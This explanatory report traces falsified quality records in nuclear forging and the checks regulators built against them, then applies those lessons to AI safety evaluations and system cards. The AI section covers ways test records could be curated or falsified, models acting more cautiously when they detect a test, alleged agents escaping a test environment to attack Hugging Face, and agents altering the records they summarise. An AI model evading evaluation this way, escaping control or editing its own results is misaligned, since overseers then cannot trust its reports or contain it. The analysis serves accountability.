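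In October, Dominique Minière of EDF told the OPECST hearing that tests on the first replica were encouraging and that EDF hoped to present a robust case by the end of the year. He thought the outstanding questions would take a few weeks to resolve, or a few months at most.

Areva applied for reinstatement in January 2017, but ASN found the case insufficient because the tests on the two replicas were not similar enough, nobody had tested the effect of welding, and the method did not match the one Areva was using for the Flamanville vessel. Areva revised its file in June and again in October. IRSN raised its objections about the reference temperature on 18 January 2018. Twelve days later, *Le Creusot Forge Problems ‘Are Now Behind Us’, Says French Regulator* (Dalton, 2018) reported ASN chair Chevet's view that the carbon problem was over, but it had not yet been resolved at Fessenheim.

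Framatome ran the missing tests and presented the latest results on 27 February to ASN's standing committee of experts on pressure equipment. GPESPN's *Avis relatif au dossier de justification de la tenue en service* (2018) records that the committee accepted the replicas as representative. The calculations now raised the reference temperature by 50 °C to allow for the suspect metal, and the new tests gave no reason to change that figure. EDF had also promised to keep the emergency feedwater for the steam generators above 15 °C, so that it would chill the steel less in an accident. The committee concluded that the short crop did not make the generator unfit for service.

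Two of the experts, Jean-Claude Autret and Yves Marignac, attended the discussion but declined to help draft the opinion because they believed the anomaly arose from fraud. Their colleagues noted the irregularities and left them to ASN.

ASN lifted the suspension on 12 March 2018, almost twenty months after imposing it. It noted that an independent organisation had monitored the mechanical tests and that lifting the suspension did not prejudge any legal proceedings.

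Areva and EDF had thought since 2016 that the shell was good enough, and the tests later supported that view. But they did not have this evidence in 2016, and the weld tests and local reference temperatures came only after ASN and IRSN had objected. If the regulator had accepted the companies' engineering judgement, the reactor would have restarted much sooner, and probably safely, but without anyone having properly tested the companies' argument.

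IRSN also warned that a technical justification could resolve only part of the problem. The assumption that such a shell will not break depends first on strict use of approved manufacturing methods. The manufacturer knowingly departed from those methods, and good results from a replica cannot change that.

EDF was also confident about the Flamanville 3 shell, because the crop had fallen short by less than at Fessenheim. It planned replicas there too.

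### Carbon and records in the safety dispute

EDF generally argued that nuclear engineers leave large margins. Minière told the hearing that deviations like those at Le Creusot use up some of the margin without making the reactors unsafe. Marignac answered that proof of mechanical strength could not repair a system based on trust in manufacturers. Monique Sené, speaking for the local information committees around French nuclear sites, said it was no longer enough to rely on a document that someone else had filled in.

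Minière, Marignac and Sené were largely arguing about different things. Minière was defending particular parts, and the later tests mostly support him. Marignac and Sené were objecting to how everyone had come to trust the parts, an objection the altered files support.

The London consultancy Large and Associates took up both questions in a September 2016 review for Greenpeace. It described serious irregularities in both the forge's manufacturing and its quality documents, for reactors in France and abroad. In January 2017 the American group Beyond Nuclear based a petition to the NRC on the review. The petition named seventeen operating reactors and asked the NRC to shut them until their Le Creusot parts were inspected and tested. Otherwise, the petitioners wanted the inspections done at the next planned outage. They also wanted every operator to explain under oath how it checked its suppliers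 for excess carbon and how reliable the suppliers' quality certificates were.

Excess carbon and false records overlap less than the petition implied. The highest carbon levels reported at the French hearing, around 0.4 percent, were in steam generator parts from the Japanese forge JCFC, and nobody there presented evidence of altered JCFC files. The inspectors described American marked files that concerned heat treatment, forging temperatures and alloy content, and none of the six notices was about carbon.

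In a draft decision in June 2018, the NRC (2018) assessed the risk from excess carbon by comparing an affected vessel head or steam generator head with the wall of the reactor vessel. The wall is under more stress, its welds are likely to contain more and larger flaws, and years of radiation have made its steel more brittle. Research and experience nevertheless show that the wall is very unlikely to fail, so a head with the highest plausible carbon content should be even less likely to fail.

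An industry study's calculations supported this. Using the highest carbon content measured in the field, the study put the yearly chance of a crack through the wall below the NRC's limit of one in a million. It found that carbon would have to be more than twice as high as observed to matter for safety. NRC inspectors had also visited Areva's American office in March 2017 and found that the carbon levels in the records they reviewed met the code.

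The comparison with the vessel wall is the strongest part of this reply. The NRC assumed that the carbon was there and asked what would happen, so the comparison does not depend on the forge's honesty. Its argument that the parts complied with the rules is weaker. The NRC cited the absence of any sign that they did not comply, and noted that no supplier or operator had sent it a defect notification about carbon. Both kinds of warning would normally start with someone at the forge recording the problem and reporting it.

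The NRC denied every request. It thought inspections or sworn statements would not change its assessment of the risk, and chose to keep monitoring new information. The petitioners had also asked for carbon tests on metal from the vessel head at Crystal River 3, a closed plant in Florida, where cutting out samples would not have endangered anything. The NRC replied that Areva had not listed the plant as having parts from Le Creusot, but that the NRC might later buy such samples for research.

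In 2017 the NRC had removed the part of the petition about possibly falsified quality documents and referred it to a separate process for handling allegations. NRC's *Entergy Operations, Inc.; FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company; Vistra Operations Company, LLC* (2018), the final decision of 2 August, therefore concerned only carbon. Beyond Nuclear had sent no comments on the draft. The decision did not address Beyond Nuclear's question about how operators knew that a supplier's certificate was true, which calculations about carbon could not have settled.

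## Checks on source data in nuclear supply, 2018 to 2026

The French regulator, ASN, addressed false certificates before the NRC closed the Beyond Nuclear petition. Its *Note aux exploitants d'installations nucléaires de base* (2018), a letter dated 15 May, went to every French nuclear operator and to the manufacturers of nuclear pressure equipment and transport packagings. ASN gave operators until 1 September to explain how they met its requirements for preventing, detecting and dealing with fraud.

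### The letter of May 2018

ASN wrote that proven and suspected cases made up a tiny share of nuclear activity, and that existing checks had caught some of them. But those checks mostly looked for mistakes, and ASN now wanted operators to allow for the possibility of deception.

In the letter, ASN used a model from sociology called the fraud triangle. According to the model, a person who commits fraud feels some pressure, such as fear of losing a job, sees an opportunity, perhaps because nobody checks the work, and has an excuse. One of ASN's examples of an excuse was "there is a lot of margin", which is close to what TEPCO's staff had told themselves about cracks. ASN told operators to look for these conditions at their contractors and to watch contractors in financial difficulty more closely.

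It also told them to make unannounced checks and cross-checks, to train maintenance staff to recognise counterfeit parts and false documents, and to give employees and contractors' staff an anonymous way to report fraud. It suggested retesting purchased goods. Because falsification is hard to detect afterwards, operators applying for an authorisation were to consider having a third party watch the work or repeat the tests.

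No French rule expressly required an operator to tell the regulator about a fraud. If a forged document had no direct effect on safety, the operator could deal with it privately. In a letter, ASN asked operators to report every case as soon as possible and to send an analysis of causes and consequences within about two months. This went further than the American Part 21, which requires a supplier to report a deviation only if it could create a substantial safety hazard. But this was a request, and the letter did not mention a penalty for ignoring it.

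### Hinkley Point C

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) responded to the Le Creusot case by inspecting one of the forge's customers, NNB GenCo, the EDF subsidiary building the Hinkley Point C plant in south-west England. ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector’s Inspection of NNB GenCo Ltd.’s Supply Chain Management Arrangements* (2018) describes visits in October and November 2017 to the forge, the construction site, and NNB GenCo's offices in Bristol and Paris. Eleven inspectors took part over seven inspection days.

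ONR was broadly satisfied with the improvements at the forge. It rated the overall result amber, meaning that some arrangements were below standard, and raised five formal issues with NNB GenCo. Most were about the company's quality system, its improvement plan and unclear leadership on quality. One was that NNB GenCo produced no evidence of how it had collected the lessons of Le Creusot and passed them on to its other main contractors. ONR saw no current risk to the public and had timed the inspection so that the company could fix the problems before work sped up.

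The amber rating applies to how NNB GenCo organised its checks. ONR was not looking for false records, and this kind of inspection, like the first audit of Le Creusot, can miss altered results.

### The ALCOA+ principles

In its 2018 letter, ASN also called for each piece of data to be attributable to the person who produced it, legible and permanent, recorded at the time of the work, original and accurate. Drug regulators had long used the same list under the acronym ALCOA.

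| Principle | What it requires | Example from a forge or laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who made it | A technician logs in to the test machine under her own name |
| Legible | Anyone who needs the record can read it | The furnace chart has clear ink and a marked scale |
| Contemporaneous | People record data as they work | The press operator notes the steel's temperature when he reads it, not at the end of the shift |
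| Original | The first record survives | The laboratory keeps the impact machine's own data file as well as the typed report |
| Accurate | The record matches what happened | The machine shows 48 joules and the report gives 48 |
| Complete | Nothing is missing, including failures and repeats | Three failed samples appear beside the three that passed |
| Consistent | Dates, times and sequence agree | No tensile test has a date earlier than the heat treatment it followed |
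| Enduring | The record lasts as long as people need it | The laboratory uses bound notebooks and backs up its server |
| Available | People can retrieve the record on request | The archive can produce the test data for a ring forged thirty years ago |

ASN's letter already required durable and accessible records, so ALCOA+ mainly adds completeness and consistency. Completeness most directly addresses selective reporting. A laboratory that leaves out its failures could meet ASN's five original conditions for every figure it reports, but it would not meet ALCOA+.

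In 2026 AFCEN, the association that writes French design codes for nuclear equipment, published two industry guides on data integrity, one on assessing important data using ALCOA+ and the other on important mechanical data for "N1" pressure equipment, the class that includes reactor vessels and steam generators. ASNR's *Inspection d'EDF chez le fournisseur Union des Forgerons* (2026) calls the guides an important step but adds that companies must also become more professional at checking their suppliers' data. ASNR was formed at the start of 2025, when ASN merged with its technical adviser, IRSN.

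### Le Creusot in March 2026

On 17 March 2026, ASNR inspected the Le Creusot plant, which was making sections of the main coolant pipes for the EPR2, EDF's next series of reactors. According to ASNR's *Contrôle de la fabrication des équipements sous pression nucléaires* (2026), the inspectors visited the Vulcain laboratory and sampled its results for a trial pipe section. They checked the source data of tensile tests, chemical analyses and metallography (the study of the metal's structure under a microscope). They found the data intact, the tests easy to trace and the laboratory's organisation robust.

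ASNR's inspectors went back to the first record, where a changed value would have stood out, whereas EDF's inspectors before 2016 did not. The ASNR inspectors' letter does not show how many results they checked, which limits what a reader can conclude. If they checked 30, for example, and would have recognised any false one, finding none would rule out only a falsification rate above about 10 percent, and only for that one trial piece.

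The inspectors also found that all the laboratory's staff shared one login on the tensile-test machine, because the computers' operating system did not allow individual accounts. The operator then typed a name into the software, and a reader could check that name against the signature in the laboratory notebook.

This arrangement does not meet the condition that data be attributable, which the inspectors quoted from the 2018 letter. Le Creusot had done more than any other plant to prompt that letter eight years earlier. The weakness is fairly narrow, since the notebook would normally reveal a wrong name. But if someone reopened a result a week later and changed it, the login would not identify the person, and the notebook might have no entry for that day. Framatome said it was considering solutions, and ASNR proposed to look again at a later inspection.

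### Union des Forgerons in July 2026

The inspection of Union des Forgerons, a forge at Méréville that also serves aerospace and defence customers, mainly examined how EDF monitored its supplier. EDF was buying replacement safety valves for its reactors' pressurisers. Trillium assembled the valves using parts from Union des Forgerons, which bought its steel elsewhere. A false number could enter the records at any of these levels.

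EDF's own monitoring guide required its staff to check a sample of the data they received against original documents, such as laboratory reports and steelmakers' certificates. When the inspectors asked what EDF had done at this forge since 2024, its representatives listed two checks, one in 2024 and one in 2026. In each, EDF had compared a steelmaker's report with the copy in the forge's final report and found that the forge had copied it correctly. EDF had never checked the source data for the numbers that the forge produced itself.

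EDF planned to introduce a checklist there called E903. It covered safety culture, changes to document versions and the use of correction fluid, but had no item on source data. Checking for correction fluid was reasonable because inspectors had found signs of its use at Le Creusot in 2016, but that check would not catch someone who retyped 42 joules as 98 in a report.

The inspectors also read the forging records for valve parts. The procedure set a maximum of 1,150 °C at the start of forging. For one part, workers had recorded 1,157 °C and 1,153 °C as it left the furnace, but had not filled in the temperature at the start of forging. The steel may well have cooled below the limit on its way to the press, but nobody could show that it had. The forge's technical check the next day was supposed to include the temperatures, but the checker approved the incomplete record.

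The records had a similar gap for the forging ratio, a measure of how much the press has stretched or squeezed the metal. The plan gave dimensions for the cold part, but workers had measured it only while it was hot and slightly larger, which overstates the ratio. The difference probably did not matter. The hot length of 363 millimetres divided by the planned starting length of 179 gives 2.03. Steel shrinks by only one or two percent as it cools, so the true ratio was probably about 2.0, above the 1.9 in the plan.

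These gaps look like carelessness. In October 2024, the forge's own system for recording possible irregularities logged a more worrying case, in which someone at the company changed a value in a document for a nuclear component without leaving a trace. The inspectors ran out of time to investigate and asked EDF for its analysis. ASNR did not accuse the forge of fraud and judged the forge's analysis of several past deviations satisfactory. But it wrote that suppliers had altered source data in many cases over several years, and that such changes could hide defects, intentionally or not.

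### Japan Steel Works

A case in Japan had already tested whether large customers knew how to investigate a supplier that might be lying. In May 2022, Japan Steel Works (JSW), which makes parts of reactor vessels and steam generators for plants around the world, disclosed that its Muroran plant had altered chemical analyses, hardness readings and residual stress measurements, mainly for power-station turbines. According to ASN's *Irregularities in equipment manufacturing at Japan Steel Works* (2023), JSW at first said that its nuclear products were unaffected because an independent quality department oversaw them.

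EDF led a joint investigation with Orano, Framatome, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, Westinghouse and General Electric. Their audit of JSW found no irregularities in the products for French nuclear plants. Then in November, a JSW-appointed committee that included outside lawyers reported irregularities in twenty nuclear components, the oldest dating from 2013. Six of the cases concerned EDF orders.

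ASN went to Japan in December to find out what had gone wrong. The customers had asked for test reports, operators' work records and source data, the same kinds of document involved in the turbine cases. JSW supplied what they requested. But its staff had used "internal communication sheets" to record how they dealt with irregularities, and nobody had asked for those. ASN's *Monitoring of outside contractors* (2023) points out that earlier cases at other suppliers had also involved such internal documents. The marked files at Le Creusot are one example.

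The six companies had therefore learned to ask for source data but not to ask whether the supplier kept a second set of records. Source data might not have been enough to reveal some of the irregularities anyway. In one case the forge had reworked a part on the press without declaring it. A reader could see genuine results from later tests on that part and still not know about the extra step. Some of the companies also based their analysis on JSW's own investigation.

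Their access was poor too. During the first investigation EDF could speak only to the plant's quality assurance group, which ASN later found had been involved in the irregularities. Employees did not make up for the missing documents either. *日本製鋼所 (JSW) の不適切事象について* (2022), a summary by 北海道電力 (Hokkaido Electric Power) and ten other Japanese power companies, quotes JSW's admission that staff had often failed to report misconduct until the committee raised it with them.

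The case is weaker evidence about whether the 2018 letter deterred anyone, because at least some of the falsification came before it. Only one of the affected French parts, a ring supporting a steam generator nozzle at Cruas 1, was in service, and EDF concluded that it was sound. The affected turbine shafts and spent-fuel casks for Japanese customers had not left the factory.

### What each check can catch

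Comparing a certificate with the source data can expose any change made after the test machine gave its reading, but not the use of a sample from better steel, because the machine then accurately measures the wrong piece. More frequent checks of source data give a determined cheat more reason to swap the sample. At JSW, ASN's inspectors therefore saw value in having a third party mark the test pieces and in recovering them afterwards, as well as in source data that nobody can alter.

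The five falsifications below would have responded differently to the main checks.

| Falsification | Comparison with source data | Observation during the work | Independent retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied pellet diameters, Sellafield | No, the typed numbers were apparently the only record | Yes | Unlikely, most pellets were probably sound |
| Rigged containment leak test, TEPCO | No, the instruments gave the rigged readings | Yes, if someone watched the air lines | Yes |
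| Altered cable report, South Korea | Yes, using the Canadian laboratory's original | Yes | Yes, the cable later failed |
| Altered impact energies, Gravelines 5 | Yes | Yes, if someone saw the test | Perhaps, since the true results ranged from 42 to 165 joules |
| Undeclared forging step, JSW | Not from test data | Only during the extra step | Only if it had damaged the steel |

Observation catches the widest range of falsification, but only while the observer is present and can see the work. When ASNR returned to JSW in November 2025, its inspectors had to watch the forging from a separate room for safety reasons and then view video of workers measuring the ingot. The video did not show the measurement clearly, and by then the forge had begun the next step, so nobody could repeat the measurement. ASNR's *Contrôle de la fabrication des ESPN* (2025) records that the inspectors could not judge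 whether the operation complied.

They also found that JSW had never calibrated the laser ruler it used to measure ingot length. Each crew checked the ruler against a part of the press 11,800 millimetres long and accepted an error of 10 millimetres. The ingot was about a third of that length, so a 10-millimetre error would change the result by roughly a quarter of one percent. That would matter only if the forging ratio were very close to its minimum of 3. Still, comparing the report with the source data would not have revealed the missing calibration, because the figures would have matched.

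At Union des Forgerons, ASNR distinguished between reviewing documents later and checking on the spot. A later review works well for values that a machine records automatically, but if a worker reads a temperature by hand, only someone present can tell whether the reading is right.

Independent retesting can reveal the steel's actual properties even if its records are false. Union des Forgerons already had some risky raw material checked before forging, and these checks had found repeated ultrasonic failures in certain types of steel. It was also considering chemical analysis of incoming metal whose certificates reported values close to a limit. This is a sensible way to choose samples, since a small falsification is most useful when it moves a failing value just inside the limit. It would miss invented values well within the limit, so some samples should still be chosen at random. A French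 order of December 2015 makes later retests easier by requiring manufacturers to keep leftover material from N1 parts, as ASN (2019) explained in a letter to AFCEN.

Individual logins record who entered or changed a value, so an investigator who finds one false result can look up everything else that person entered. They may also deter people who would otherwise feel anonymous. However, colleagues can share passwords, and logins do not detect false values, so an authorised user can still enter an invented number under his own name.

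Staff can report things that no document records, such as an instruction to repeat a test until it passes. Confirming a certificate with its issuer can miss collusion between a supplier and its customer, and staff reports are the best chance of catching it.

### Informants and the yearly count

ASN opened a website for informants in November 2018 and had received 22 warnings by May 2019, according to Insurance Journal (2019). In 2025 the regulator received 89 reports through the website and other routes, according to ASNR's *Les activités nucléaires* (2026). About a fifth concerned major nuclear installations. Much of the latest increase involved minor matters such as the handling of old smoke detectors. Twelve reports led or were due to lead to checks during inspections.

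ASNR replaces informants' names with pseudonyms. Only a judicial authority could make it break confidentiality, and none has done so. This protects informants far better than Japanese officials did in the TEPCO case. ASNR prefers people to leave contact details because it often needs to ask them for more information.

ASNR also publishes a yearly count of cases of counterfeiting, falsification or suspected fraud.

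| Sector | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 7 | 13 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| Plant operation | 6 | 10 | 22 | 76 | 66 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 13 | 24 | 43 | 104 | 120 |

The 2025 total of 120 includes suspected cases and cases that ASNR later cleared. Of these, 71 were confined to a single site. Typically, a worker signs for a job in a controlled area without having entered it. Inspectors can test such a signature by checking whether the person was there that day. Another 32 cases concerned suppliers and included hidden weld repairs and parts bought outside the traceable supply chain.

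ASN attributed the jump in 2024 to better detection by operators, especially EDF, to its own inspection campaign and to publicity for the informant channel. This is plausible because falsification itself is unlikely to have risen ninefold in four years. Inspections that looked at fraud also increased, from more than 70 in 2024 to more than 120 in 2025. But ASNR does not report proven cases separately and keeps the details confidential, so readers cannot tell from the count how common falsification is.

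Few cases reach a prosecutor. The regulator referred three in 2024 and one in 2025, which followed an alert. ASNR also reports one conviction, of a person who had falsely certified compliance with a technical rule. ASNR inspectors had discovered the false report.

### Costs and limits

Much of this checking requires inspectors to travel to the factory and fit in with its schedule. The forging operation at JSW was around midnight, and ASNR's inspectors spread nine hours of work over three days to see part of it. In 2025 ASNR carried out 61 inspections of nuclear pressure equipment, 40 of them in factories and 17 abroad. The programme is substantial, but manufacturers and operators still do most of the checking.

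Nuclear companies do not always carry out checks on their suppliers. Framatome's own rules called for it to inspect steam generator forging at JSW every three months, but it made no inspections between 3 February and 15 October 2025, less than three years after false nuclear records were discovered there. In 2022, EDF had told ASN that JSW's safety culture training was settled, although the extra training had not yet taken place.

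Better records also require better equipment. ASNR reports that some nuclear suppliers still make too little use of computers to track manufacturing. The shared login at Le Creusot existed because the operating system could not do what the regulator wanted. A supplier that sells only a few parts to nuclear customers may decide that the business is not worth the cost of replacing such systems.

After the first JSW disclosures, the customers specified that the company should keep source data for 20 years. ASN's inspectors questioned this because earlier investigations had needed internal documents more than 40 years after manufacture. Under the 20-year rule, if JSW forged a shell in 2022, it could delete the test data in 2042, when the steam generator containing the shell might have decades left to run.

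## Where AI safety records can be altered or selected

AI developers, like forges, test their own products and write the documents that others use to judge them. When a company releases a major model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do, which risks the company tested for and what safeguards it added. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, treats three new models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. Developers can also use their test results to support a safety case for using a model in a particular way. Readers see the conclusions and some tables, but rarely the underlying evidence.

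### From test run to system card

Suppose a company wants to know how often a new model refuses dangerous requests. Its staff choose a checkpoint, which is one saved version of the model, and fix the settings, such as the model's instructions, its tools and how long it may reason. They send it 400 requests and save the full transcripts. A person or another AI model then scores each answer. Staff exclude any runs that failed for technical reasons, calculate the refusal rate and put it in a table. Whoever writes the system card decides which tables to include.

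The transcripts are the source data. Someone could falsify the record at any of these steps, or curate it so that true entries mislead.

| Step | Falsified record | Curated record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The card names the released version, but staff tested another | Staff test several versions and report only the most cautious |
| Test settings | The card lists 50 attempts per task, but staff ran 10 | Staff try several settings and report the one with the best result |
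| Raw transcripts | Someone deletes a harmful answer | The card prints three refusals picked from hundreds of mixed answers |
| Scoring | Someone changes a verdict from "harmful" to "harmless" | Staff try several scoring rules and report the kindest |
| Exclusions | Staff log a harmful answer as a software crash | Staff look for technical faults only in runs with bad results |
| Summary table | 31 harmful answers become 13 | A good average hides one type of request that the model rarely refuses |
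| System card or safety case | The card describes an outside review that never took place | The card leaves out a test that the model failed |

Comparing the summary table with the transcripts would expose a changed total or verdict, but not an edited transcript unless another copy existed. It would also miss most cases where someone had selected which records to include, as with a forge's test reports.

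A company wants its model to have a high refusal rate but a low score on tests of whether it can break into computers, because a low score there makes the model look safer. The company could get a low score by giving the model poor tools or too little time. Readers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, an effort researchers call elicitation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared model reports with a checklist for chemical and biological tests and found all of them weak on elicitation conditions and examples of test material.

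Some system cards also don't make clear which model version was tested. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) tracked whether developers had run their final safety tests on the version they released. It recorded that some had, but apparently found no mention of this for others. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for reporting this kind of context, since even a rigorous evaluation can mislead if the developer reports it selectively.

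### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection concerns a popularity ranking, not a safety test. On the website Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question, and the site turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the one they preferred. In early 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's ranking for models that handle images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

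Private testing inflates scores because each score is an estimate with some random error. If a company submits N variants, with estimated scores s₁ to s_N drawn from the same distribution, then for any N of at least two

E[max(s₁, …, s_N)] > E[s_k].

The company that publishes the highest score is therefore partly publishing its luckiest error.

To check this on the real site, the team submitted two copies of one of its own models without telling the organisers they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If these were 95 percent margins, two copies of one model would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

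How much a company could gain is less clear. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both can't be right under the same assumptions, because more variants should produce a larger gain. Singh and colleagues also had no access to the scores of other companies' private variants, so they showed that Meta had the opportunity to select, but not how much it benefited. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking and had complained to the organisers about how rarely its model appeared. The paper discloses this, and the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on the researchers' motives.

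### Why the best of 20 looks too good

The same effect can distort a safety test. Suppose a company has 20 variants of a model, and each would refuse 80 percent of dangerous requests in the long run. It tests each variant on 400 requests. The standard error of each score, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

Each score is then roughly 80 + 2Z, where Z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of 20 such draws averages about 1.87. The highest-scoring variant therefore averages about 80 + 2 × 1.87 = 83.7, which is 3.7 points too high even though nobody has altered anything.

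Selection matters more if the company has to reach a threshold. The last column below shows the chance that at least one variant scores 83 or more.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score | Chance that one reaches 83 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 7% |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 13% |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 29% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 50% |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 75% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 99.9% |

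These figures assume that the errors are independent. If every variant answers the same 400 requests, they share some of the luck and the excess is smaller. In practice the variants also differ in quality, so the winner is probably somewhat better than the rest. A fresh test of the winner would show how much of its score was due to luck. In this example, it would score 80 percent on average.

Workers at Sellafield did something similar when they turned a failed pellet 90 degrees and looked for a diameter that passed. An AI company may have a better reason to take several measurements, because it normally ends development with several candidate models and has to choose one. The error is using the same score to choose the model and to report how good it is.

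### Disputed results in 2025 and 2026

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model, not the version that people could download. Meta disclosed this in the announcement, but the software developer Willison missed it at first and later corrected his post, *Initial impressions of Llama 4*. Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Arena's organisers said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that it had tuned this version to please human voters. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

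Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. The Decoder reported that Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is strong evidence of a curated record because it comes from a senior insider and fits what the organisers found. The results measured how capable and likeable the model was, not how safe it was.

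A dispute in September 2026 was more closely related to safety. OpenAI changed several figures in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra after publishing it, and archived copies of the page preserved the earlier ones, according to *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026). Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, fell from 4.2 to 2 percent within hours and then went back to 4.2. The rate for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and back. For a while, Astra's rate therefore appeared to be almost five times lower than its predecessor's instead of about three times lower.

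OpenAI said that evaluations vary by a few points and that it had made fixes so that the figures were its best estimate of how the available models perform. That may be true, since the rates for both models moved together, which suggests a change in the test set-up more than an invented number, and some of the other changes favoured Anthropic, a competitor. But two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items. With 200 items, the standard error at 4.2 percent would be about 1.4 points, so the change could be noise. With 5,000 items, it would be about 0.3 points, so something about the test must have changed.

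OpenAI also raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5 to 11.5 percent, then considered reverting it because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The lower score is fair to customers comparing products, but anyone assessing how much harm the model could do inside the company, or if stolen, needs the higher one.

Other disputes have concerned what OpenAI tested and whether it followed its own rules. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* complained that GPT-5.4 Pro had no system card, though the related Thinking model had one. A later update added that earlier Pro models had also lacked cards, and that Pro was probably the Thinking model using more computing power to answer. The update still argued that OpenAI should have tested the stronger system, which is reasonable if extra computing power makes it better at dangerous tasks.

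In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It judged from indirect tests and expert opinion that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it admitted that it had no definitive test. The two sides disagreed about how to read the framework and how strong the evidence was, but the Midas Project did not claim that anyone had altered a result.

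Two American states have made more serious allegations in court. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its attorney general said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026). California sued in November over an incident in July, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested such models under close control. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators full details. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. These are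 allegations, and withholding incidents would be different from changing test data.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in October 2026 arguing that AI safety needs the rigour of a nuclear plant. He complained of a culture that rushed from launch to launch and left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

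None of these cases is a proven falsification of a safety record, and no such case against an AI developer seems to be publicly known. This is only weak reassurance, because outsiders seldom see an AI company's transcripts. EDF's inspectors at Le Creusot also found no false results while they read only the submitted files.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found no clear sign of selective reporting. It compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading companies had publicly reported with their abilities on other benchmarks. Selective reporting should make models look better on the reported ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method is fairly crude because it counted a benchmark as reported if even one company had used it once, so it could miss a company that hid only its own bad scores.

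### How an AI model differs from a forging

Testing the steel in the Fessenheim shell meant forging two replicas and destroying them. An AI company can copy a checkpoint exactly and rerun the same test without damaging anything. In principle, this makes an invented result much easier to expose than it was at Le Creusot.

Outsiders often can't repeat an AI company's tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in that card. Some depended on the company's internal testing software, a large computing budget or settings it did not offer to the public. According to the analysis, this is common across the industry. The Fessenheim shell stayed where EDF had installed it, but companies update and withdraw AI models, so a reviewer a year later may be unable to get the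 version that the company tested.

Even with the right version, a second run will usually give a different score, because most models choose their words partly at random. If two honest runs each have a standard error of 2 points, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The runs will differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in twenty. A reviewer who gets 80 percent therefore can't conclude that a reported 84 was false. Steel test results also vary, as the true ones for Gravelines did, and in both fields the original data is stronger evidence than a retest. A developer who has kept the transcripts can show how it got 84.

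A forging behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, but an AI model may detect clues in a prompt that it is in a test and respond more cautiously than it would to a real user. The transcripts would be genuine and complete and the scores correct, but the measured refusal rate would be higher than the rate in ordinary use. The closest nuclear parallel is TEPCO's rigged containment test, which also produced accurate instrument readings. But TEPCO's staff intended to deceive, while an AI company may not know that its model behaves differently during tests.

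AI agents that run tests and summarise the results may also write or alter the records themselves.

### What the law requires

California's law on advanced AI took effect on 1 January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper (2026). The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026.

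| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance | The attorney general can sue over false statements | Similar ban to California's | Fines for giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
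| Informants | No retaliation, and an anonymous channel inside large companies | Apparently left mainly to general labour law | No retaliation, and confidential channels | The EU's whistleblower directive |
| Independent audits | Voluntary | Not required | Yearly from 2028 | No yearly audit, but the Commission can order its own evaluation |

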